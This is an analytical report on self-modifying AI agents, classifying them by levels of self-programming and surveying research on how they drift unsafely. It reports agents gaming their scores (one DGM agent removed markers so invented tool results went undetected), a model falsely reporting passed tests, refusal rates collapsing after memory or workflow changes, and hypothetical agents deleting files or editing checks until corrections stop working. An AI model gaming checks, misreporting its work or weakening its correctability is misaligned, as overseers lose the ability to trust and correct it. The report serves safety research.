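Koch finds no uncontroversial example of an artificial system in the evaluative regime. Designers or a fixed higher criterion usually govern any change to a system's reward. The DGM, for example, cannot edit its selection criteria.

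The strongest later candidate is the system in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026). Like Hyperagents, it keeps an archive of self-editing programs, but each program also contains evaluators. For example, one part writes code and another reviews it, and the reviewer's grades help decide which programs the system develops further.

The search runs in epochs. During each epoch, one frozen reviewer grades all the coders while the system develops possible replacements for that reviewer. At the end, the system tests the reviewers on code changes that people have already accepted or rejected. It compares them using a cautious estimate of accuracy that each reviewer would probably exceed with more tests. A reviewer that is right in 9 of 10 cases gets an estimate of about 0.64, while one that is right in 85 of 100 gets about 0.78, so the second would win.

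If a new reviewer takes over, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one, because otherwise it would compare programs by two different standards. If each reviewer's measured accuracy is within η of its true accuracy on the full set of human decisions, a replacement can be less accurate than its predecessor by at most 2η, or 4 percentage points when η = 0.02.

Changing the reviewer seems to help the search. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the best evolved coder solved 82.1% of the test tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with fixed evaluators. That experiment also used the benchmark's own tests, so the reviewer only supplemented a fixed measure. Writing research papers has no such measure, so that search relied on the reviewer alone. A panel of AI reviewers that took no part in the search accepted 40.5% of the resulting papers, compared with 21.8% for the baseline.

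The criterion that selects coders and writers therefore changes, and the system produces the replacement. But past human decisions determine which reviewer takes over, and the scoring code stays fixed. This is the second case in Koch's evaluative lock, in which the change is judged by another criterion that the researchers state.

An optional feature goes further by putting papers that a displaced reviewer accepted into a pool and giving later reviewers credit for rejecting them. Part of the standard for choosing reviewers then depends on which papers earlier reviewers accepted. In the experiments, this made reviewers equally strict with papers written by people and by AI. However, the researchers still wrote the rule that rewards these rejections, and that rule would penalise a reviewer for accepting a good paper in the pool.

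*VeriEvolve* (2026) reviews this system and others, including agents that revise their own benchmark but keep Lean's proof checker fixed. In each case, an improved evaluator must still pass an external check, such as a formal verifier or human judgement.

Self-rewarding training, which Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a weaker anchor. A language model grades its own answers and then trains on those grades, which changes how it grades later answers. If we count the training procedure as part of the system, this is a plausible case of blind revision, because the criterion changes but nothing selects the new version. But the written grading instructions stay the same, so we could also say that only the model's way of applying them changes. Iacob and colleagues warn that such training can drift, and they use human decisions as an anchor to prevent this.

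Whether any of these systems is an example depends partly on how strictly we read Koch. His definition requires only that a system change a criterion it has used to judge changes, which the Red Queen Gödel Machine does. But he excludes cases where a fixed higher criterion governs the change. He also argues that some standard must stay fixed during any revision, so an uncontroversial example would need a higher criterion that the system could revise at another time. Designers have a good reason not to build such a system, because without a fixed criterion they can't easily tell a better evaluator from a more lenient one.

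### Model weights and hardware

A system could also change parts that Hyperagents keeps fixed. Ren and colleagues count updates to a model's weights, as well as changes to its harness, as self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems might eventually modify their execution environment and even their hardware.

The depth of a change depends on what the changed part does, so these targets don't form a fourth level. If the file-keeping agent retrains the model that predicts which files the user will need, it changes a low-level rule. If it retrains the model that proposes new planners, it changes a mechanism, and if it retrains the model that scores those planners, it changes a criterion. In self-rewarding training, the same weights produce both the answers and the grades, so one update can change both a rule and a criterion.

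A faster processor finishes the same programs sooner, while a network card, with the software to use it, gives the agent new primitives. New hardware changes the criterion only if it affects how the agent scores its changes.

The system boundary, the line between what counts as the system and what counts as its surroundings, does grow. A language model doesn't normally change its weights while people use it, and engineers retrain it from outside. If we include the training software and whatever starts it in the system, we can describe the same retraining as self-modification. Koch points out that this changes which system we are describing and doesn't make the original model any better at modifying itself.

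Widening the boundary of what an agent can modify can still make the system harder to control. As long as the language model is frozen, designers can undo a change to the agent's behaviour by restoring its old code, and can compare the old and new code to see what changed. If the agent can also retrain the model, designers have to save the weights as well, and they learn much less from comparing two sets of weights than from comparing two programs. An outside checker also gives no protection if the agent can modify the machine the checker runs on.

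## Unintended change: how it arises and what has been measured

Even if the file-keeping agent's checker runs on a separate machine that the agent can't modify, the agent can still change for the worse, because the checker enforces only the rules its designers thought to write. An unintended change is a lasting change in behaviour that neither the designers nor the stated goal called for. It can arise without an attacker, through the ordinary process of keeping whatever seems to work.

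Such changes arise in four main ways.

| How the change arises | Lowest level | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| A change that helps on tested tasks harms untested behaviour | One | Regression tests |
| The system passes a check without doing what the check stands for | One | Evaluators it cannot edit |
| A flaw in a stored primitive reaches every program that uses it | Two | Checks before storage and reuse, rollback |
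| A change makes later corrections less effective | Three | Tests of correction, limits on capacity |

### Gains on tested tasks, losses elsewhere

At level one, experience alone can make a system's behaviour worse. Suppose users rate the file-keeping agent after each task and give the highest ratings when it has freed a lot of disk space. The agent may start deleting spare copies without being asked. It still follows its rule, because one copy of every file remains, and tests of the tasks that users request would show nothing wrong.

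In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of harm in agents built on language models. They looked at four parts an agent can change: its memory, its model's weights, its tools and its workflow (the sequence of steps it follows on each task).

In one memory experiment, a coding agent fixed software bugs for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. The model's weights and the method for using these notes did not change, so the agent remained at level one. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without its notes and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

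In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent ran for 100 rounds and answered ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models records of past cases in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. In one medical test, the records showed reassurance earning good feedback, and a model told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. On average, the models took a harmful shortcut in 71.8% of the 40 cases, but never did so without the records. The result shows that misleading experience can affect strong models. Because the researchers wrote the records themselves, it doesn't show how often an agent's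 own experience will mislead it.

Retraining a model's weights can cause the same problem, though it isn't self-programming by the editorial's definition. Models trained on data they had generated became less safe, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Researchers tested two models every ten steps over 200 steps of training, and safety declined gradually in both.

The workflow experiment changed how the agent produced every program, which makes it a level-three change. A separate optimiser spent 20 rounds looking for a workflow that solved more programming problems. The winning workflow generated three answers and picked one. When a request was harmful, the selection step sometimes picked the most detailed answer, which was also the most harmful. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of requests for harmful code that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

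Simple instructions reversed only part of the damage. The researchers told the agent that had notes to treat them as references and make its own decision. In the last step of the new workflow, they added an instruction to consider safety.

| Part changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

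Extra safety training raised one retrained model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

Later experiments also found that safety can decline as agents improve. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. Using a test called SEABench, Das and colleagues found safety failures alongside gains on tasks as agents' harnesses changed. Zhao and colleagues studied a web agent with fixed weights and found that records of completed tasks made it take more unsafe actions. With records of refusals, it took fewer but also refused more legitimate requests, which a test using only harmful requests would have missed.

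### What regression tests catch

A regression test checks whether a new version still does what the old one did correctly. For the file-keeping agent, a test could include spare copies that the user hasn't asked it to delete, and fail any version that deletes them.

Pu and colleagues report on TeSearch, a method by Cheng and colleagues that searches for a small but sensitive set of tests. On a simple coding agent, TeSearch's tests rejected 59.9% of revisions that changed the agent's behaviour, compared with 25.3% for the tests in the software's own repository. TeSearch's tests also rejected 4.0% of revisions that left behaviour unchanged.

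The better tests therefore still missed two in five of the behavioural changes. If they detect each change independently, they will miss at least one of three changes about 79% of the time. They also don't show whether a change is harmful, since a useful improvement changes behaviour too. Determining that requires a person or a more specific test.

### Passing a check without doing the work

A level-one system can use the actions it already has to get credit for work it hasn't done. For example, if the file-keeping agent gets full marks even for empty copies, it can copy an empty file to the backup disk and rename it "report". A level-three system may also be able to change the records that a check uses, as one of EURISKO's heuristics did when it credited itself with other heuristics' discoveries.

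The DGM did something similar in an experiment on false tool reports. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that, after a long series of tool calls, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a call and an invented result as plain text. In one case, it reported that six software tests had passed when it hadn't run any. The researchers gave the DGM the task of preventing this.

To detect false reports, they had special markers added to the agent's record whenever a tool really ran. A model imitating the record would tend to copy the markers, so markers in the model's own text were evidence of an invented call. On each task, an agent earned one point if no false reports were detected. If it earned that point, it could earn a second for using a tool every time it called the model. Its score was its average over three SWE-bench tasks.

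After 150 cycles, one agent had scored 1.67 by making real progress on the problem. Another had a perfect score of 2.0, but it had removed the markers, so the model had none to copy. The detector would then find nothing even if the model kept inventing results.

While editing themselves, the agents could not see the functions that calculated the score. Zhang and colleagues found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see these functions. Hiding them evidently helped but wasn't enough, because the agents could still remove the markers the functions relied on. A safer design would log tool calls outside the agent and compare the model's reports with that log. Similarly, an evaluator for the file-keeping agent should open the backup rather than rely on its file name.

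Pu and colleagues describe an experiment, by a team led by another Zhang, in which an agent's skills and its evaluators developed together. When the researchers removed the fixed reference points, almost every report passed on one measure of quality, while a separate score for the skills improved.

A system that can game its checks may not always do so. In the DGM's main coding experiments, Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, and most changes were ordinary improvements to the agents' tools and methods.

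### Flawed tools that stay in the library

At level two, a mistake can spread through reuse. Suppose the file-keeping agent writes "archive" without checking the copy against the original, and copying silently fails for one file in 1,000. A program that archives 100 files has about a 10% chance of losing at least one. Across 50 such programs, that chance rises to over 99%, and the agent would lose five files on average.

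Shao and colleagues tested whether agents create and reuse unsafe tools. They gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks, each pair built around a different security weakness. The first task was harmless, such as unpacking a compressed folder, and the agent could make a tool for it. The second was similar but risky, such as unpacking a compressed folder containing a file path that pointed to a sensitive part of the system.

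On average, agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. In 34.5% of the tasks the tool was flawed, and in 31.0% the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary safety check. Testing tools before storing them would therefore address only about half of the unsafe cases. The agent also has to check whether a tool suits each new task, which is easier if the tool has a contract.

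The experiment has some limits. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the judge and one of the eight models, and the failure rate alone doesn't show how often agents would have made the same mistakes if they had written new code for each task.

Agents were even worse at rejecting unsafe tools from elsewhere. The researchers made 371 test samples by hiding malicious code in eight popular software projects, then asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.28%. When told to assess safety first and refuse unsafe projects, it refused 69.0%. The researchers also suggest scanning every new tool and having a second model check it again before each reuse, but they didn't test this.

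A flaw is hard to remove once other parts of the system depend on it. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, point out that a dangerous tool can remain in a library through every later version because it is useful. They tested 40 deliberate attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent that modifies itself, and found that all of the malicious content persisted.

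A bad lesson can persist after its source is deleted. If the file-keeping agent wrote "archive" after studying its task records, the tool would still work the same way without those records. In an experiment described by Pu and colleagues, Roesner and Kohno found this kind of persistence in Hyperagents. They added tasks involving websites whose security certificates no outside authority had verified. The meta agent then told the task agent to skip certificate checks. Later agents inherited this instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after the system had evolved further on a clean benchmark.

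The designers could remove such an instruction by rolling back to a version from before it appeared. The DGM's archive makes this possible by recording each agent's ancestors and code changes. But rollback can also remove useful work. If a flaw entered at revision 20 and the designers discovered it after revision 60, returning to revision 19 would discard 41 revisions.

Designers can avoid some of this loss by recording which programs use each primitive, so that they could repair "archive" and retest only the programs that depend on it. There is still little evidence about how well repairs last. Pu and colleagues cite another 2026 survey, by Chen and colleagues, that found few studies of repair across later versions.

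### Losing the ability to correct a system

Suppose the file-keeping agent's checking rule uses a list of protected files, which must stay in their folders. The designers can correct the agent by adding files to this list, but it is empty in all their tests.

At level three, the agent can rewrite the rule. One revision skips the list, which makes the agent faster without changing any test result, so the acceptance rule keeps it. Later, the agent archives a template that staff use every day. The designers restore the template and add it to the list, but the agent archives it again because the revised rule doesn't check the list.

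The agent removed a step that seemed useless because no test depended on it. It was not trying to resist correction. At lower levels, this step is safe as long as the agent cannot reach its own code. If that code were in a folder it manages, the agent could damage its checking rule with "delete" or "rename".

Lin and colleagues make the general point that a system that can redesign itself can change any safety check inside it. Designers can put the check outside the system, and they can also test whether corrections still work. After each revision, they could add a random file to the protected list in an isolated copy of the system and confirm that the agent leaves that file alone, a test that the faster rule would have failed.

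### The utility-learning tension

A system can also change itself in ways that look useful on the evidence available now but weaken the conditions it needs to learn reliably from any finite set of examples. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this the utility-learning tension in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*.

Their main theorem is about the capacity of a family of rules, which they measure by its VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of cases for which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers.

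Suppose the file-keeping agent learns which files to archive, using rules of the form "archive every file older than t days". For a single file, either answer is possible with a suitable t. But if one file is 10 days old and another is 20, no value of t archives the newer file and keeps the older one. The VC dimension of this family is therefore 1. If the rule instead archives a file when a polynomial of degree d in its age is positive, the answer can switch up to d times as age increases, and the VC dimension is d + 1.

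Now let G contain every rule that the agent could reach through its own revisions. The theorem states that G is learnable if and only if there is a finite number K such that

VC(G) ≤ K

"Learnable" means that, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of random examples is enough to find a rule almost as good as the best one in G. The same number must be enough for any mix of files the agent might encounter.

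A standard result shows that if the capacity is bounded and there are enough examples, every rule's measured error is close to its true error. The rule that does best on the examples is therefore nearly as good overall as the best rule available. The gap between measured and true error is roughly proportional to √(K/m), where K is the capacity and m is the number of examples, so doubling the capacity requires about twice as many examples for the same accuracy.

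If the capacity is unbounded, for any m we can find 2m files on which the rules in G produce every possible pattern of answers. Suppose the agent encounters only these files, all equally often. After m examples, it has seen at most half of them, and every pattern of answers for the rest still fits some rule in G. If the correct answers are random, it will be wrong about half the time on files it hasn't seen, so its expected error is at least 25%, even though G contains a rule that makes no errors.

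The limit on capacity has to apply to all reachable rules together, not to each version of the agent separately. Each version might choose from a set containing only one rule, which has a VC dimension of 0, while the combined set across all possible versions has an unlimited VC dimension.

### Limits on capacity

An agent can cross this limit through steps that each seem reasonable. Raising the polynomial's degree by one never worsens the best fit to the current examples. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent can continue this way indefinitely if such a step is always available and its utility function gives a bonus for capacity. Few designers would include that bonus deliberately, but without a limit, other utility functions could also let capacity keep growing.

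Their remedy accepts a revision only if it meets two conditions. The revision must reduce the error on separate validation data by at least 2ε + τ, and its rules must belong to a family of capacity at most K that the designers fixed in advance. Here ε is the largest likely difference between measured and true error for any rule in that family, and τ is the smallest improvement worth accepting. This remedy differs from the two-gate rule that separates failed tasks from successful ones.

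The old and new versions' measured errors can each differ from their true errors by up to ε, so requiring the measured error to drop by at least 2ε + τ ensures that the true error drops by at least τ. With ε = 0.02 and τ = 0.01, the measured error must fall by at least 5 percentage points. If the true error starts at 20% and the best rule in the family has an error of 5%, the agent can accept at most 15 revisions, because each one lowers the true error by at least 1 point.

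The designers can reuse the same validation data for every revision because the bound ε covers every rule in the fixed family. This no longer holds if they choose the family or the thresholds after looking at the data.

As with the other statistical acceptance rules, the guarantees apply only when the examples are independent and come from a source that does not change. The theorem also describes the worst case, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often learn much better than such bounds predict.

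Strictly speaking, every real computer meets the theorem's condition. There are fewer than 2^(b + 1) programs of at most b bits, so yes-or-no rules written as such programs have a VC dimension of at most b. But for programs of up to one megabyte, this limit is about eight million, too high to be of much use to an agent with a few thousand examples. In practice, the theorem is useful only when K is small compared with the amount of data.

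Adding a primitive can raise capacity even when the primitive can be defined from existing actions. The file-keeping agent can form 5,460 sequences of up to six steps with four actions, and 19,530 when "archive" is added as a fifth. If each sequence either succeeds or fails at a task, the VC dimension is at most 12 with four actions and 14 with five. Limiting program length is therefore not enough to limit capacity at level two, because a short program can contain primitives that each stand for many actions. At level three, the agent might also change the length limit.

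The guarantee fails if the agent can weaken the conditions that enforce it. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping those conditions fixed, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every change to them to preserve the capacity limit. They don't claim to have solved the regress this creates, and they don't say how to calculate a useful capacity limit for a system that changes several parts at once.

### Why a capacity limit is not enough

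The same three researchers later used this work to support a broader argument about safety in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026). They argue that a self-modifying system must behave well today and also remain "teachable", which means that after any permitted series of revisions, it should still be able to learn from a correction and apply it to new cases.

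A system could lose this ability by discarding information needed for a future correction. Suppose the file-keeping agent stops recording who owns each file because ownership doesn't affect its test scores. If the designers later tell it not to archive the legal department's files, it can memorise the names of the department's existing files but can't recognise new ones.

The agent could also change how strongly it responds to corrections. Suppose each of five revisions halves the weight it gives to corrections but leaves the weight on task rewards unchanged. A correction would then have about 3% of its original effect, while the agent could keep improving at its tasks. The remaining danger is that the agent changes its procedure for accepting revisions so that it rejects those that would restore its response to corrections.

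The 2025 theorem supports only part of this argument. It shows that too much capacity can make learning unreliable, but an agent can also become hard to correct by losing capacity. A family that contains only one rule satisfies VC(G) ≤ K for every K, but no correction could make the agent choose a different rule. Designers therefore need to preserve some capacity as well as limit it.

Wang and colleagues therefore propose minimum standards for learnability and capacity reserved for future corrections. They also suggest giving the system a small batch of corrections and measuring how much it changes.

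Direct evidence is limited. A small simulation by Wang and colleagues illustrates how visible performance can stay almost the same while corrections lose their effect, but they don't claim to have confirmed this in deployed systems. They also cite research showing that neural networks can lose their ability to learn after long training. They hypothesize that agents may have an incentive to become less teachable, but the protected-file example shows that corrections can also stop working because of an ordinary attempt to save time.

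### Comparing harm across levels

No published study seems to have compared the harm from all three levels under equal conditions. The closest comparison comes from two experiments by Shao and colleagues that used the same benchmark of requests for harmful code. Refusals fell by 45.0 percentage points after the level-one change to memory and by 30.7 points after the level-three change to the workflow. But successful requests for harmful code rose by 20.0 points after the memory change and by 28.7 points after the workflow change.

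Which change was worse therefore depends on the measure. The experiments also used different models, and the workflow agent started out much less safe. The experiments still show that changes at level one can cause serious harm without any new primitive or change to the generator.

The DGM experiments compared editable and fixed editors more directly, but they measured coding ability and whether new agents could still edit code, not safety. Pu and colleagues found that studies of systems that revise their own improvement methods focus on gains in ability and seldom test safety and human control in the same versions.

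A fair comparison would start with three identical agents and give them the same tasks and amount of computation. The first could only store its experience, the second could also add tools, and the third could also rewrite its generator. After each revision, an outside evaluator would test their performance, their behaviour on tasks they hadn't practised, and their response to corrections. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment many times, because a single highly rated refund was enough to change the customer-service agent's behaviour.

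## Placing a real system on the scale

Researchers can compare levels only if they agree on which level each system has reached. They may disagree even when they use the same definitions, because a system's level can depend on what they count as part of it.

### A procedure

We can place a system in four steps:

1. State the system boundary, the virtual machine and the period of time.
2. List what the system itself can change within that boundary and period.
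3. List what stays fixed.
4. Assign the highest level for which there is evidence of an actual change.

The boundary comes first because it determines whether the system or something outside it made a change. Retraining a language model, for example, counts as self-modification only if the training software is inside the boundary. Koch asks authors to state their boundary and to say so if they move it between examples.

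A system's level also depends on the period considered. In one of Koch's examples, the reflex that pulls a limb away from harm follows a fixed rule during a single brief episode, but spinal circuits can change over longer periods. Likewise, an agent that only composes plans during a task might rewrite its planner between tasks.

The third step checks the second. If we can't put some part of the system on either list, we have probably drawn the boundary too vaguely. The fourth step separates what a system is allowed to do from what it has done. An agent that is allowed to edit its planner but has only added "compress" has reached level two, though its designers should still prepare for level three.

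### Testing whether the method of learning changed

A record of edits doesn't always show how deep a change went, because an agent can rewrite its planner's code and go on planning exactly as before. Koch proposes a transfer test to judge the depth of a change. A change to a local rule should affect what the system has learned but leave how it learns much the same, whereas a change to the method should also alter how it learns on several new tasks.

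Suppose the file-keeping agent changes itself while practising on folders of reports. We then test the old and new versions on three unfamiliar kinds of folder: photos, invoices and music. If both versions need about 20 attempts to learn each kind, the change was local. If the new version needs only 10 for each, its method of learning has probably changed.

A larger library could help an agent find good plans sooner even if its planner hasn't changed. For example, adding "archive" to the library A may help it find a good plan for photos sooner. To rule out the library as the cause, we have to compare the old and new planners using the same library.

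*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calls this kind of comparison a swap test. The test runs an earlier and a later improver from identical starting systems, with equal budgets, and then evaluates the systems they produce. Equal starting scores are not enough. Suppose systems A and B both score zero, and any improver would add 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. If the earlier improver works on A and the later one on B, the later one appears better by 0.7, although the two are equally good.

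Few studies have run this test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, and 26 claimed to have produced a better improver. Twenty-three of the 26 reported some related comparison, but only four compared earlier and later improvers from identical starts with matched budgets. In one of the four, on a system called MetaRSI, the original improver raised one copy of the system by 4.9 points, and the updated improver raised another by 7.2 points.

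The audit excluded the transfer experiment in Hyperagents because it moved the task agent together with the meta agent. That criticism does not apply to the November 2026 revision, in which Zhang and colleagues also moved the meta agent alone and still found a large gain. However, they matched the number of cycles in their comparison, but not the amount of computation.

A system can reach level three without passing a swap test, since the editorial's definition doesn't require a change to be an improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) grades the two cases separately. On that paper's scale, a system reaches L2 when later updates inherit a revised process, and L3 when controlled tests show that the revised process learns better.

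### Eight systems

The table includes two systems this report has not yet described. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps those that score well on a test its users supply. SIA, which Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues introduced in a 2026 paper of the same name, changes both an agent's harness and its model's weights.

| System and boundary | What it can change | What stays fixed | Highest level |
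|---|---|---|---|
| Classical planner | The plan for each task | Actions, search method | One |
| DreamCoder, with its training program | Programs, library, the network that guides its search | Starting language, compression objective | Two |
| Live-SWE-agent, during one repair | Its plan, its tools | Language model, command line | Two |
| AlphaEvolve, without later uses of its programs | Programs and, optionally, its own prompts | Language models, users' tests | One, or three if it changes its prompts |
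| DGM | Tools and working methods | Language models, benchmark, choice of parents, step that suggests improvements | Three |
| Hyperagents, main experiments | Task agent, meta agent | Language models, tasks, evaluation, choice of parents | Three |
| SIA, with its Feedback-Agent | Task agent's harness and weights | Feedback-Agent, task, test that scores answers | Three |
| AI laboratory, with its staff | Models, code, training methods, evaluation criteria | Nothing permanently | Three, but in a weak sense |

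The planner is at the bottom of the scale. Wang counts planning as self-programming because the system, rather than its designer, assembles the plan at run time. One could argue that the planner doesn't belong on the scale, because it always returns the same plan for the same problem.

DreamCoder is a borderline case. Training its network only adjusts numbers, which the editorial doesn't count as self-programming. But the network determines which programs DreamCoder tries first, so Koch could count the training as a change to a control rule. The transfer test can't settle this by itself, because DreamCoder's library grows at the same time. We would have to compare the old and new networks using the same library.

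AlphaEvolve's level depends on its settings and on what we count as part of the system. If it only rewrites its users' programs, it remains at level one. When it also revises the instructions in its own prompts, it changes how it makes programs. One of its programs also sped up part of the training of Google's Gemini models, on which AlphaEvolve runs. If we count that training as part of the system, AlphaEvolve has changed part of the process that produces its generator, though the speedup did not make the resulting models better at writing programs.

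### A system that trains its own weights

SIA has a task agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and a Feedback-Agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. After each run, the Feedback-Agent reads a full log of what the task agent did. It then either rewrites the harness or chooses a training method and starts a round of training.

In one experiment, the system had to match descriptions of Chinese criminal cases to one of 191 charges. The first version was right 13.5% of the time. Changes to the harness raised this to 50.0%, where progress stalled. The Feedback-Agent then switched to reinforcement learning, and accuracy rose to 70.1%. Hebbar and colleagues write that the training ran the model's programs on the test cases, so the final figure probably overstates the system's accuracy on new cases.

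If the boundary includes only the task agent, another system modifies it from outside, and the task agent only writes programs. If the boundary includes the Feedback-Agent, the whole system changes how its programs are made and reaches level three. But the Feedback-Agent never changes, so nothing that SIA learns from legal cases makes it better at improving an agent for the next task. Hyperagents is also at level three but has an editable improver and fixed weights, the opposite combination, so systems at that level can differ in which parts they change.

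### An AI laboratory

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, cite an Anthropic essay on how much the company's models help build their successors. Anthropic reports that Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026. The essay lays out stages that run from people writing all the code to agents designing and training the next model. It places current practice at the second-to-last stage, where agents delegate work to other agents, and describes choosing which problems to work on as the remaining bottleneck.

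If Anthropic's 80% figure counts lines, the model writes about four lines for every line a person writes. That is far below the several hundred to one that Thórisson and colleagues predicted for a successful general intelligence. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, though, because Anthropic's figure covers newly merged code and not everything the system contains.

The figure doesn't determine a level either. If the system includes only Claude and its tools, it writes programs and may add new tools, which puts it at level one or two. If the system includes the whole company, it can change everything, including its criteria for a good model. But including the designers makes the scale almost meaningless, because a software company in 1990 would also have reached level three, since its programmers rewrote their own development tools.

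It is more useful to draw the system's boundary around the models and the software they run, leaving the staff outside. The system's level then depends on which changes the models make and keep without a person deciding. The share of code the models wrote isn't enough to determine the level, because it leaves out who chose the task, who approved the result and how much of the code affects training.

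Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, called recursive improvement "indirect" when people use steadily better software to build better AI, and "direct" when the system is responsible for every modification. He argued that the indirect kind was not really self-improvement, because the scientists stayed the same. A laboratory whose models write most of its code but whose staff set its direction lies somewhere between the two.

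### Objections to the scale

Goertzel argues that the distinction between learning and self-programming depends on how an architecture is divided into infrastructure and content. He imagines two systems that run the same ten processes. System A is a simple operating system for such processes, with these ten loaded into it. System B has them built in. If both systems improve one of the processes in the same way, A has only learned new content, while B has reprogrammed its infrastructure.

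The same problem can arise within one system. Goertzel's architecture, OpenCog, could store its reasoning procedure either as ordinary source code or as a small program in its knowledge store. He sees no fundamental difference between changing the source code and changing the stored program.

Stating the virtual machine, as in the first step of the procedure, makes each answer definite. It doesn't tell us which description to use, though, so two researchers could still place equivalent systems on different levels. Goertzel suggests treating self-programming as a matter of degree:

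degree of self-programming = amount learned about a feature × how critical the feature is to intelligence

Suppose we could measure both from 0 to 1. If the file-keeping agent scores 0.5 for what it learns about its planner, and the planner's criticality is 0.8, the degree is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If it learns as much about the user's folder names, which have a criticality of 0.02, the degree is 0.01. The result no longer depends on where the agent stores its planner. This measure also covers a case that designers might overlook, in which something the system created, such as "flag", becomes more important than the code they wrote.

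Criticality is hard to measure. We would need to know how changes in each feature affect the system's intelligence across many environments and goals, and Goertzel acknowledges that his formal definition of intelligence is not a practical test. His formula also doesn't count changes that make a system worse, which matter most for safety. For now, the formula is more useful as a warning than as a replacement for the levels.

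Wang's distinction between reprogramming behaviour and rewriting source code makes NARS hard to place on the scale. If we count only the files a system can edit, NARS ranks low, because its inference rules never change. But it can revise all its beliefs, including those its designers put in, and these beliefs determine which steps it combines and which goals it pursues. Experience could therefore change how NARS makes plans while its source code stays the same.

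A system can also rewrite its own code without changing what it does. Yampolskiy describes computer viruses that do this to escape detection while keeping the same underlying algorithm. A list of edited files would make this look like a deep change. In the second step, we should therefore list changes by what they do, and we can use the transfer test when that is unclear.

A third objection is that the levels don't always build on one another. Ikon Flux can change the principles by which it makes programs but needs people to add some primitives, and AlphaEvolve can change its prompts without keeping a library of new actions. Three separate answers are clearer than a single level: whether a system composes programs, whether it adds primitives, and whether it changes the principles by which it does both. For Ikon Flux, the answers would be yes, only in part, and yes.

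### What other scales capture

Yampolskiy classifies systems by what their changes to themselves achieve. Self-modification alone brings no improvement, as in viruses that modify their own code. Self-improvement makes a system better at its tasks, usually with diminishing returns. Recursive self-improvement makes a system better at improving itself, and such a system could replace its original algorithm several times. In 2015, he knew of no working example of recursive self-improvement.

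The editorial's levels record none of these differences. Yampolskiy also points out that even a change to the improver may bring only brief gains. His example is a program that makes other programs faster and then processes its own code. The first round might make it 20% faster, the second 3%, and later rounds hardly at all, so its speed would level off at about 24% above the original.

A review that is not yet peer-reviewed, *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026), proposes five levels modelled on those for self-driving cars.

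| Level | Who or what makes the changes |
|---|---|
| L1, manual | People make every change |
| L2, assisted | The system suggests changes, and people validate and apply them |
| L3, programmatic | The system makes and validates changes by a fixed method |
| L4, bounded recursive | The system also rewrites that method, within a limited domain |
| L5, general recursive | The same ability carries over to many changing domains |

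This standard accounts for the role of people, which the editorial leaves out. A laboratory whose staff validate and apply every substantive change would reach only L2, which the review regards as a precursor to self-improvement. The standard also separates SIA, which has a fixed improver and fits L3, from Hyperagents, which comes closer to L4. Hyperagents doesn't fully fit L4 because the review counts evaluating and selecting changes as part of the improvement method, and Hyperagents keeps most of that fixed.

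Chen, Wang and Qu sort 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 along two axes. The first is what a system improves: its behaviour in use, its behaviour through training, its evaluator, or the process of AI research. The second is who validates the improvement. People may review each change, audit a process guided by an automatic signal, or take no part.

This gives evaluators their own category, which contains 318 of the papers, whereas it is unclear whether the editorial's level three includes them. In nearly all the papers in the survey, an automatic signal guides the improvement while people audit the outcome. Very few concern systems that revise their own evaluators without human review. The counts are approximate, because the researchers sorted most papers by keywords in titles and abstracts, and one person made the corrections.

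Chen, Wang and Qu point out that their axes omit whether the objective is still the right one and how a system develops over time. A system that improves its answers, then its evaluator and then its research methods would occupy three separate categories, with nothing to show that it was the same system throughout. If the first step of the procedure stated the period, we could assign a level to each period and list the levels in order.

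The editorial separates composing programs from adding primitives, but the five-level standard and the two-axis survey do not. None of these scales distinguishes definable primitives from non-definable ones.
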